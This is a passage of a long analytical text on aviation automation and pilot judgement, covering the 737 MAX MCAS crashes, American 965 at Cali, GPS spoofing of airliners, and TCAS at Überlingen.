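Before MCAS activated, the false angle had already produced a false minimum speed, and the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate towards it. The false angle also made the two airspeeds disagree, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the automatic thrust, and the engines stayed at takeoff power. The crew received no alert explaining this. The mode display showed "ARM" instead of the usual "N1", a change that was easy to miss while the stick shaker was active.

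The crew disconnected the motor 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, but by then the stabiliser had moved more than two units further nose-down. They pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for the next two and a half minutes to hold the nose up, and it dropped when only one of them pulled.

The pilots could have relieved this force with the trim wheel, but air loads on the tail resist the wheel and grow roughly with the square of the speed. Between the first activation and the reconnection of the motor, these loads rose by a factor of (367/267)², or about 1.9. Pulling on the column also makes the wheel harder to turn. When the first officer said the wheel was not working, the aircraft was 2.5 units out of trim at 340 knots, according to FlightGlobal. Older Boeing manuals described a technique in which pilots let the nose drop for a moment, trimmed while the load was off, then pulled up and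 repeated. The crew were only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when they disconnected the motor, which left little height for this.

The switches had also changed. On the previous generation of 737, one switch disconnected the automatic trim and another disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could in principle have stopped the automatic trim and kept their own, although the procedure told them to use both switches. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both kinds of trim.

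Reconnecting the motor went against the November instructions, but by then the motor was probably the only thing aboard strong enough to move the stabiliser. If the captain had held the trim switch for about ten seconds, he might have regained roughly two units of trim and could then have disconnected the motor again before MCAS restarted. He trimmed only in two short bursts, and MCAS activated for the fourth time five seconds after the second burst.

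### Disputes over Ethiopian 302

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of a false angle-of-attack reading. The American and French investigators agreed that MCAS contributed, but thought the report had neglected the crew's role. After the Ethiopians left the NTSB's comments out of the report, the agency took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). Aviation Week made the same criticism in an article titled *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

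In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French BEA focuses its objections on the 76 seconds before MCAS first acted. The stick shaker should have prompted the stall recovery procedure, and the airspeed disagreement message should have prompted the unreliable airspeed checklist. Both first require the autopilot and automatic thrust to be off, but the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot and left the automatic thrust on. The BEA thinks neither pilot saw the airspeed message. It also faults the crew for trimming too little and for not reducing power when the aircraft flew too fast.

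These are fair criticisms, and the one about power is probably the most important, because lower speed would have made both the column and the trim wheel easier to move. But the two procedures also conflict, since the first requires lowering the nose and the second requires setting it 10 degrees above the horizon. The crew had to decide within seconds of takeoff which warning to believe, and the first officer had flown 361 hours in total.

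The investigators also disagree about what the crew had been told. The NTSB called the Ethiopian finding that MCAS documentation was missing misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. The BEA added that Ethiopian Airlines passed it to pilots only through an electronic document system, which could not show whether they had read and understood it.

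Investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The American and French investigators concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the vane. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau lists flight control and electrical faults from the previous months and points out that a bird strike cannot explain them, but those faults don't rule out a bird strike on the day of the crash. The left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in under a second, and an anti-ice warning followed a few seconds later, which fits a broken vane with a broken heater wire. Whatever the cause, one bad sensor should not have been enough to activate MCAS.

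### The four-second pilot

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The usual guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion, and no single failure may cause it. The lower rating depended on the crew's response, and it made it possible for MCAS to rely on one angle-of-attack vane.

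According to the NTSB, Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. Engineers commonly allowed a pilot one second to recognise such a fault and three to react.

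MCAS could move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, which is about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten. A Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", according to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee. Boeing kept the rating because it expected airline pilots to respond faster. It also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would trim each one away.

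The simulator tests gave pilots an unrealistically clear problem. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate the false angle of attack that would cause this in flight, so the pilots got no stick shaker and no speed or altitude disagreement messages. The NTSB criticised this omission in September 2019 and concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The simulator research on surprise is consistent with that conclusion.

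All three crews trimmed against MCAS, so Boeing was partly right. None lost control after a single activation, even though Ethiopian 302's captain took five seconds to start trimming after the first one ended. But Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would trim away the whole force every time and would soon recognise a runaway.

### Would a trained crew have coped?

Some pilots and commentators argue that the crews already had everything they needed, because the runaway stabiliser procedure was a memory item on every 737. It tells pilots to hold the column, disengage the autopilot and automatic thrust, disconnect the stabiliser's motor and trim by hand. Pilots can stop the stabiliser this way without knowing what is moving it.

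The flight on 28 October is the best evidence for this view, because its crew knew nothing about MCAS but still used the switches and landed safely. The procedure also included disengaging the autothrottle, which might have saved Ethiopian 302 because it would at least have drawn the crew's attention to the engine power.

However, pilots first have to recognise a runaway, and MCAS did not behave like a typical one. In its analysis, Boeing described continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches, then stayed off for five seconds. Another function, the speed trim system, regularly turns the trim wheel during normal hand flying, so a moving wheel alone was not alarming. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The Lion Air crews formally had full authority to stop MCAS, but first they had to work out that something was repeatedly moving the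 stabiliser, while the stick shaker warned of a stall and the instruments disagreed.

Ethiopian 302 does not clearly support either side. The crew recognised the problem and used the cutoff switches fairly quickly, but they skipped part of the procedure and disconnected the trim motor while the aircraft was badly out of trim. The FAA's November directive said that crews could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the control column, but it mentioned this only as an option in a note, where it was easy to overlook. Pilots in the simulator sessions that the BEA describes felt it was instinctive to trim for as long as necessary, though they knew they were in a simulator and recognised that trimming for so long was unusual in normal flight.

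Crews saved one of the three flights, so the estimate of *d*, the share of dangerous failures from which crews recover, is about 33 per cent. With so few flights, the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent. Still, the MAX fault was very likely harder to handle than the loss of airspeed on the A330 and A340, from which crews recovered in 93 per cent of cases. At that rate, the chance of losing at least two of the three MAX flights would have been only about 1.4 per cent.

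The FAA seems to have overestimated *d* even after the first crash. The House committee reported that, in a December 2018 analysis, the FAA assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly and still predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the design. The FAA let the MAX keep flying with the new instructions while Boeing worked on the software. Any mistakes the crews made do not justify that decision, because a safety assessment has to be based on the pilots airlines actually employ.

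### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. Boeing describes three changes to MCAS:

- It activates only if both vanes agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false angle.
- The pilots can always overcome its maximum movement with the control column.

If the vane readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by as much as 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this check would have stopped MCAS on all three. The crews would still have had a stick shaker and unreliable speeds, but they could have held the aircraft steady.

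Comparing the two vanes can miss an error they share. When the vanes differ, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so it can only turn MCAS off. That is acceptable because pilots can fly a MAX safely without it, and losing it is much less dangerous than having it act on false data.

Boeing also had to fix an alert meant to tell crews when the vanes disagreed. The alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, including Lion Air's, because the software had tied it to an optional display. The FAA required simulator training on the MAX, which Boeing had earlier worked hard to avoid. The training is useful, but the new limits on MCAS matter more because they work even if a crew never diagnoses the fault.

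### The 2020 law and the FAA's later rules

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For significant design changes, it directed the FAA to require safety assessments that use "realistic pilot response times". Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, as MCAS can.

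The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had modern crew-alerting systems. Congress then exempted the last two versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick-shaker warning. Airlines must also fit these to existing MAX aircraft, by a deadline counted from when the MAX 10, the largest version, is certified. The exemption was a compromise, since two different alerting systems within one family could also confuse pilots.

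In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, with revised guidance. The rule is stricter about single failures and about hidden faults that leave an aircraft one failure away from disaster. The guidance still allows manufacturers to count on the crew to respond correctly if the warnings are clear and the response needs no exceptional skill or strength. Boeing believed MCAS met much the same conditions.

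The rule, still in force in 2026, applies to new applications for certification. In 2019 the NTSB had gone further and asked for manufacturers to re-examine existing airliners wherever an assessment had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to consider every alert that might accompany the fault. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, but it is less clear how far the agency has got. Boeing could have checked them in the simulators it already had, by feeding in a false angle of attack without warning and timing the responses of ordinary airline crews.

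## Wrong waypoints and false satellite positions: American 965 and GPS spoofing

The false angles on the 737 MAX came from faulty sensors, but nothing was faulty on American Airlines Flight 965. The computer steered the Boeing 757 accurately towards the wrong radio beacon, which one of the pilots had selected. The aircraft hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995, and 159 of the 163 people aboard died.

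### How one letter turned the aircraft

Cali's airport is in a long, narrow valley with mountains up to 14,000 feet on either side, and its controllers had no radar. The flight had left Miami nearly two hours late. According to the official Colombian report, Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the controller offered the crew a straight-in landing on runway 19 instead of the approach they had planned. They accepted after a four-second discussion, and then had to find a new chart, reprogram the flight management computer and descend faster.

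The chart for the new approach showed a beacon called Rozo near the runway, with the identifier R. One of the pilots typed R into the computer, which listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first. The pilot chose the top one, which was Romeo, in Bogotá.

Both beacons used the letter R and the same radio frequency. The navigation database could not hold two beacons in one country under the same identifier, so its supplier gave R to the beacon at the larger city and filed the other under its full name, ROZO. Rozo was therefore not on the list, and the crew did not know this.

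The aircraft had just passed another beacon, Tulua. According to the database coordinates, Rozo was 31 nautical miles south-southwest of Tulua and Romeo was 132 nautical miles east-northeast of it. The aircraft turned left and flew roughly east for about a minute while descending.

The computer correctly accepted the entry. Romeo was a real beacon at the stored position, pilots often fly direct to distant beacons, and the computer could not tell from the letter R which beacon the pilot meant. Software could have warned that the new waypoint was four times as far away as the runway and in a very different direction. But it could only have prompted the pilot to confirm the entry, because a crew diverting to Bogotá would have entered the same thing.

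### Why the crew's check failed

The 757's computer requires a pilot to confirm a route change. The map shows the new course as a dashed line until a pilot presses a key to execute it. In the investigators' simulator, the line to Romeo ran off the map to the east-northeast. The airline's rules also required the pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval first. This procedure is much like the "management by consent" that Billings favoured, and it failed as he had feared, because a pilot consented without checking the new course.

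The pilots noticed that something was wrong. The first officer asked where they were and, nine seconds later, where they were headed. They tried to find out from the computer, and the captain kept searching for Tulua, which was now behind them. He had accidentally removed it from the route several minutes earlier by programming a direct course to Cali. Aeronautica Civil thought his training had encouraged him to persist. Pilots learned that the computer either worked or failed completely, so a confusing display seemed like a typing error they could fix by entering more commands.

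Better evidence was available. Runway 19 points almost due south, and the aircraft was flying east. A radio receiver tuned to the beacons' shared frequency would probably have picked up Rozo, which was much closer, and its needle would then not have matched the map. The controller thought the captain's questions made no sense. He told investigators that he would have said so to a Spanish-speaking crew, but didn't know enough English to explain.

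The crew took over the steering 87 seconds after the wrong turn began, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995*, and turned right towards the runway. They had not worked out where the mistake had taken them, and there were now mountains between them and the runway. The ground-proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the recording ended, and the first officer applied full power and pulled up. But neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had raised to descend faster. If they had done so a second into the climb, the aircraft would have been about 150 feet higher at the point of impact and might have cleared the trees.

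American Airlines had already taught more than 95 per cent of its pilots about a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain while busy with the same kind of computer. The Cali pilots had probably taken that course. The most useful response would have been to stop descending as soon as they were unsure of their position, which they could have done without first working out what had gone wrong.

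The Colombian investigators also recommended that manufacturers add terrain maps to cockpit displays and provide earlier warnings. The warning system on Flight 965 relied mainly on the radio height above the ground directly below, so it gave little notice of a steep mountainside. Enhanced ground-proximity warning systems, now standard on airliners, compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and warn about high ground ahead. They work well as long as the position, which usually comes from satellites, is right.

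### False signals that a receiver accepts

A GPS receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals. If **x** is the receiver's position, **s**ᵢ is the position of satellite *i*, *b* is the error in the receiver's clock and *c* is the speed of light, the distance the receiver measures is

ρᵢ = |**x** − **s**ᵢ| + *cb*

The receiver solves for four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock, so it needs at least four satellites. With extra satellites, it can find one whose signal doesn't fit the others. But someone who transmits a complete set of false signals can make them all fit the same wrong position, so none stands out, just as when sensors share an error.

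This is *spoofing*, as distinct from *jamming*, which drowns out the real signals so that the receiver can't provide a position. The FAA's guide for pilots, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), warns that the effects of spoofing can start late and continue after the false signals have stopped. The business aviation association NBAA (2024) quotes a specialist who calls spoofed data "incorrect but still considered valid", which is the kind of false data that the argument for a human aboard is about.

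Jamming and spoofing are easy because GPS signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres. Hunt (2026) explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, for CNN, that armies use both against drones and missiles, and that nearby airliners receive the same signals. The false position is often close to the real one, but OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Telegraph, mentions an aircraft over Poland whose GPS placed it in Lima.

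Jamming is usually the easier of the two to manage. On 9 November 2026 somebody probably jammed GPS over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. Seven aircraft on their way to Schiphol reported the problem, and all landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). But in May 2026 an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico, killing four people, while the American military was jamming GPS in the area. The preliminary report doesn't establish how far the jamming contributed, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* (2026).

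### How a false position spreads

Many systems on an airliner use GPS. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a set of slides by a Boeing navigation specialist, divides them roughly into those that compare GPS with other sensors and those that do little or no checking. Even the comparisons may not protect reliably against spoofing, because engineers designed them to catch failed signals and nobody has measured how well they catch deliberately false ones.

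The flight management computer may combine GPS with other sources. If it accepts a false position, the map shifts and the autopilot can follow the programmed route to the wrong place.

The inertial reference system needs no outside signal, but its error grows with time, typically by a mile or two an hour. Some aircraft correct this drift with GPS, in what crews call hybrid mode. A false GPS position can then corrupt the inertial one, because the software may treat the growing difference between the two as drift. Pilots began reporting this in September 2023. Thubron's *Aircraft GPS spoofing problem grows as aviation industry fails to agree* reports that OpsGroup, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, called it a "fundamental flaw in avionics design".

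A false time spreads through the aircraft's systems even more easily than a false position. Murphy notes that many functions use the aircraft's time and date without checking them. If the clock jumps, text messages between the crew and air traffic control can disappear or become invalid.

The enhanced ground-proximity system compares the false position with its terrain map. OpsGroup's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) warns that switching off GPS in the flight management computer does not help, because the terrain warning and the weather radar still receive GPS data. A crew that has corrected its map could reasonably think it had dealt with the fault. The crew at Amsterdam likewise knew that an altimeter was wrong but did not know which other systems used it.

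The receiver may also stay contaminated after the aircraft leaves the area. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) therefore reports the group's doubts about using GPS for an approach at any later point in the flight. The problem can also last beyond that flight, and Thai Airways tells its pilots to check the technical log for a note that the aircraft has recently flown through an affected area.

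### Which checks are independent

A pilot who suspects spoofing has several things to compare with the map. Some of them may have the same false position behind them.

| Check | Is it independent of GPS? |
|---|---|
| Ground beacons | Yes, if the pilots tune them by hand and read the bearing and distance directly |
| Inertial position | Only if the system is not using GPS to correct its drift |
| Clock | A wristwatch is, but the aircraft's clock may follow GPS |
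| Wind | No, the computer usually derives it from groundspeed, but pilots can compare it with the forecast |
| Heading | Largely, but it gives a direction and not a position |
| Radar on the aircraft | The echo from a coastline is, but the map drawn over it may not be |
| Air traffic control | Yes with radar, but no if the controller sees only the position that the aircraft broadcasts |

Ground beacons are the best of these where they exist. The flight management computer often tunes them automatically, but if it has a false position it may choose beacons that are out of range, so tuning by hand matters. Apollo's navigators had a similar source in the stars, which were independent of the computer's estimate.

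A controller with radar can tell the crew where they are. But many aircraft broadcast their GPS position to controllers and other aircraft through a system called ADS-B. Where controllers depend on ADS-B, the crew and the controller may agree on a false position because both get it from the aircraft's GPS.

The wind check is quick, and anyone can do it in their head. The wind is the difference between the aircraft's velocity over the ground and its velocity through the air:

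**w** = **v**(ground) − **v**(air)

Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft flies east at an airspeed of 460 knots with a 40-knot tailwind, as forecast, so its real groundspeed is 500 knots. Suppose also that its displayed groundspeed comes from GPS. If the GPS position then jumps 60 nautical miles north in one second, a computer could easily reject the jump, because the aircraft would have had to fly at 216,000 knots. But if someone has been jamming GPS for ten minutes, the receiver has no recent position to compare with the new one, which may be why spoofers often jam first.

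What happens after the jump depends on how the false position moves.

| False position | Groundspeed shown (knots) | Wind this implies | Error added in 10 minutes (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at one point | 0 | 460-knot headwind | 83 |
| Falls behind by 2 miles a minute | 380 | 80-knot headwind | 20 |
| Falls behind by 0.2 miles a minute | 488 | 28-knot tailwind | 2 |

No wind at cruising height reaches 460 knots, so a pilot who sees the top row knows the position is false. An 80-knot headwind is possible, but not when the forecast was a 40-knot tailwind, so a pilot who remembers the forecast should be suspicious. In the last row, the wind differs from the forecast by only 12 knots, which pilots see every day, but the position error would still reach 12 miles in an hour.

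An uncorrected inertial system would expose the slow error. After 15 minutes, its position would be 3 miles from the satellite position, when ordinary drift could account for about half a mile. Software can compare the two every second, whereas a pilot has to think of checking.

### Flights on which crews caught it, and caught it late

In August 2024 a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark picked up false signals near the Black Sea. Its GPS position stayed wrong for the rest of the journey, jumped occasionally, and finally placed the aircraft in the Atlantic Ocean. The crew used other navigation systems and landed normally at Newark, according to GPS World's *GNSS spoofing threatens airline safety, alarming pilots and aviation officials*. They had hours of cruise to work out the problem and plenty of independent evidence of their position.

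Meduza's *Гражданские самолеты по всему миру получают ложные сигналы GPS* (2024), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a private Embraer jet that nearly entered Iran in September 2023 because of a GPS failure. In July 2024 a Boeing 787 lost its GPS signal, and the resulting instrument problems forced the crew to break off two landings, one of them only about 15 metres above the ground. The crew prevented an accident, but with little margin. The 787 case seems to have involved a lost signal more than a believable false one.

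Pilots who recognise that GPS has failed still have to fly without it. On 25 December 2024 the pilots of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny. Fog made it hard to land using the beacons, and they gave up after two attempts. Russian air-defence missiles exploded near the aircraft, which later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people. Benoit Figuet, a researcher who tracks GPS interference, told Hunt that the interference was not the primary cause of the crash but had kept the pilots from landing where they were supposed to.

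### How often it happens

In 2024 OpsGroup surveyed flight crews about GPS spoofing and received almost 2,000 replies. About 70 per cent of respondents were highly concerned, but they had probably seen more spoofing than most crews, so the figure is a poor guide to pilots in general. OpsGroup (2024) also estimated that spoofing affected 1,500 flights a day, up from 300 in the first half of that year. It called this a 500 per cent increase, but the correct figure is 400 per cent.

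Later figures count different things.

| Source | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | June 2024 to May 2025 | 90,532 of 305,510 flights | Any GPS fault recorded on 886 monitored Boeing 777s and 787s, including lost signals |
| Thai Airways | 2024 and 2025 | 499 of 2,793 flights | Spoofing in one airline's records |
| Hunt, citing Figuet | April 2026 | About 900 flights a day | GPS interference of all kinds |
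| Hunt, citing Finland's transport agency | 2025 | 1,704 | Reports of interference, not flights |
| OBOZ.UA | 1 August in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 27, 1,394, 806 and 1,444 | Spoofed flights on a single day of each year |

The single-day counts suggest that spoofing was about as common in 2026 as in 2024, but one day a year is too little to establish a trend. In the Boeing data, which are the most detailed, 72 per cent of the flights with a fault lost the signal, 19 per cent had a false position and 9 per cent had a false date or time. About 17,000 flights therefore had a false position, or one in 18 of all flights in the data. The aircraft are mostly long-haul, so they probably cross affected regions more often than the average airliner.

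In 92 per cent of the affected flights, the faults cleared before landing. The other 7,000 or so flights landed with GPS still impaired in some way. Recovery from a false date or time was less common, at 77 per cent overall and 45 per cent for one type of receiver.

No airliner seems to have crashed because its crew followed a spoofed position. This is reassuring given the thousands of spoofing cases, but it can't be used to estimate *d*, the share of dangerous failures that crews rescue, because most of these failures probably weren't dangerous. Most of the aircraft were probably at cruising height with other navigation working, so a false position was unlikely to cause an accident even if the crew was slow to notice it.

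### When "pull up" is usually false

When the ground-proximity system gives a "pull up" warning, the pilot is supposed to climb at once, as steeply as the aircraft can, and investigate afterward. The crew at Cali had 13 seconds to respond. The warning is only useful if pilots obey it without first checking whether it makes sense.

Spoofing has made the terrain warning system unreliable. If the false position is inside a mountain range, the system can sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising safely. Thai Airways recorded 255 such warnings among 795 effects of GPS interference, about one for every two spoofed flights. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that colleagues regularly get false warnings and that this was "becoming normalized". The FAA's guide warns that pilots who lose trust in such systems find it difficult to regain.

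Pilots can be right to doubt most of these warnings and still wrong to ignore one. Suppose that 255 warnings are false and one is genuine. A pilot who ignores them all is right 99.6 per cent of the time. Let *P* be the chance that a warning is genuine, *L* the harm from ignoring a genuine one and *C* the harm from an unnecessary climb. Obeying is better when

*P* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, pilots should obey the warning whenever the chance that the terrain is real is above about 1 in 1,000. Here the chance is 1 in 256, so they should still obey it.

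The calculation changes with height, because *P* is zero at 35,000 feet, well above the highest mountain. A pilot who ignores the warning there is making a sound reasonableness judgement, and a steep climb could injure passengers or bring the plane close to other aircraft. Murphy reports that a European task force, which includes the air traffic agency Eurocontrol, considers false terrain warnings the most serious cockpit risk from spoofing, partly because of such climbs. But a crew who have learned to dismiss the warning in cruise may hesitate when they hear it in a valley at night.

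OpsGroup suggests inhibiting the look-ahead terrain warnings at cruising height if the airline's procedures allow it. This seems sensible, since it spares the crew dozens of false alarms when they need no protection from terrain. But the crew must then remember to switch the warnings back on before descending, and must decide whether the GPS receiver has recovered. A wrong date on the GPS page is one sign that it may not have.

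A false position can also prevent a real warning, which is harder to notice than a false one. If GPS places the aircraft over the sea while it is descending towards a mountain, the look-ahead function gives no warning. The older function based on the radio altimeter would still work, but it gave the Cali crew too little time.

### Automatic detection and other ways to navigate

Spoofing is no longer an absurdity that nobody has described, so engineers can write checks for it. Murphy lists several:

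- Signal authentication adds a code that shows the signal came from a real satellite. It would defeat invented signals, though not necessarily a device that records real ones and retransmits them.
- An adaptive antenna can reduce reception from the direction of the interference. Genuine signals come from above, whereas many false ones come from the ground.
- Better software can compare GPS with inertial and other sensors and stop using it when they disagree.

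These would mostly be better than a pilot at noticing the fault, especially a gradual one. They also protect systems that a pilot can't easily protect, such as the terrain warning. But they are arriving slowly. Boeing is updating receivers and warning systems on existing aircraft, while work on a common standard for adaptive antennas was only starting in 2026. The first standard suitable for certifying receivers that use two frequencies and several satellite systems should come out in early 2027. Thubron notes that certifying some new aviation technology can take a decade, and spoofers will adapt in the meantime.

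After spoofing is detected, the aircraft still needs a position from a source other than satellites. Inertial navigation can provide one for a limited time. For longer gaps, Murphy expects aircraft to keep relying on a network of ground beacons. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, in Estonia, for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids, which an alert crew could not have replaced.

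For now, crews have to do much of the work of detecting spoofing. Aleksi Kuosmanen, Finnair's chief flight instructor, told Hunt that spoofing takes up a fair amount of a pilot's mental capacity. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) warns that stress can lead pilots to focus on the technical fault and lose sight of the flight as a whole, as happened at Cali. The simulator experiments on automation bias suggest that some pilots will also accept a plausible false position without looking for other evidence.

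Pilots remain better placed than automation to decide how to respond once they know GPS is wrong. They can ask a controller for headings, choose an approach that uses ground signals, or divert to another airport. On 6 April 2026 a Finnair crew approaching Kirkenes, in northern Norway, encountered interference, abandoned the approach and made a second attempt. An automatic detector could have alerted them sooner that the position was unreliable, but they would still have had to choose another way to land.

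## Systems that outrank or replace the pilot: TCAS, Auto GCAS and Autoland

A pilot who hears a terrain warning near high ground should climb first and check afterwards whether the warning was valid. Engineers have applied similar reasoning to three other systems, because human judgement is sometimes less reliable than an automated system. TCAS tells the crews of two converging aircraft to climb or descend, and its instruction takes priority over an air traffic controller's. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter away from the ground if the pilot hasn't done so. Autoland lands a small aircraft when nobody aboard can fly it.

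### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out which of them are on a collision course. It needs no help from the ground. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' report on a collision over Überlingen, describes how it works at cruising height:

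1. About 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, TCAS gives a *traffic advisory*, "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre.
2. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft would still pass too close, TCAS gives a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb".
3. The two aircraft's computers coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". They try to keep the paths from crossing, so the lower aircraft normally goes down.
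4. Each pilot disconnects the autopilot and, within five seconds, begins to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.
5. If this is not enough, TCAS can ask for 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the directions.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the other crew. If a pilot waits *d* seconds and then accelerates at *a* up to a vertical speed *r*, the change in height after *t* seconds is

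*h* = *r*(*t* − *d*) − *r*²/2*a*

A rate of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and the recommended acceleration, a quarter of gravity, is about 8 feet per second squared. With a five-second delay, each aircraft moves about 710 feet in 35 seconds. If both start level at the same height, the results are:

| What the two crews do | Height between them when their paths cross |
|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | About 1,400 feet |
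| One follows it and the other stays level | About 700 feet |
| One follows it and the other does the opposite | None |

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

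The Zurich controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had taken the visual collision alert and the main telephone lines out of service for maintenance. He was also moving between two workstations to deal with a late Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to telephone him. An audible alert sounded in Zurich, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

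| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb, just as they start down, and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says "It says climb", and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
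| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the traffic is ahead to the right, when it is to the left |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The collision happened because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Either the controller or TCAS alone would have prevented it. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if that plane had stayed level. Eurocontrol simulations showed that the first pair of TCAS advisories would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

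The Tupolev crew had reasons for their choice. Their flight manual described controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding collisions, though it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. Russian right-of-way rules also required a pilot who saw traffic on the left at the same height to descend. None of the crew had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, because their airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS.

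The Tupolev crew also had evidence independent of TCAS, which earlier sections described as an advantage. They could see the Boeing's lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height from its lights on a dark night. The controller had radar, but the picture in Zurich updated only every 12 seconds, and the Boeing had already left 36,000 feet when the controller reported it there. TCAS recalculated every second. It had also instructed the Boeing crew, which neither the controller nor the Tupolev crew knew. The BFU accepted that pilots should have the final decision in principle, but wrote that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

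TCAS also had a weakness. After the Boeing crew responded correctly, it instructed them to descend faster, which reduced the gap between the two aircraft. It could reverse its instructions only if the height difference in the new direction had already passed 100 feet, among other conditions. This rule prevented repeated reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. But the two aircraft descended almost together, so the conditions were never met. Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the revised version reversed the advisories and would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had responded.

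FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the accident report criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, more widely than any other party, and that Skyguide accepted it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. The criticism seems fair, because a second controller would probably have seen the conflict in time to solve it with one routine instruction.

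### The rule after Überlingen, and how well crews follow it

Before the collision, ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. American pilots had always learned to do so, and ICAO now agrees, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

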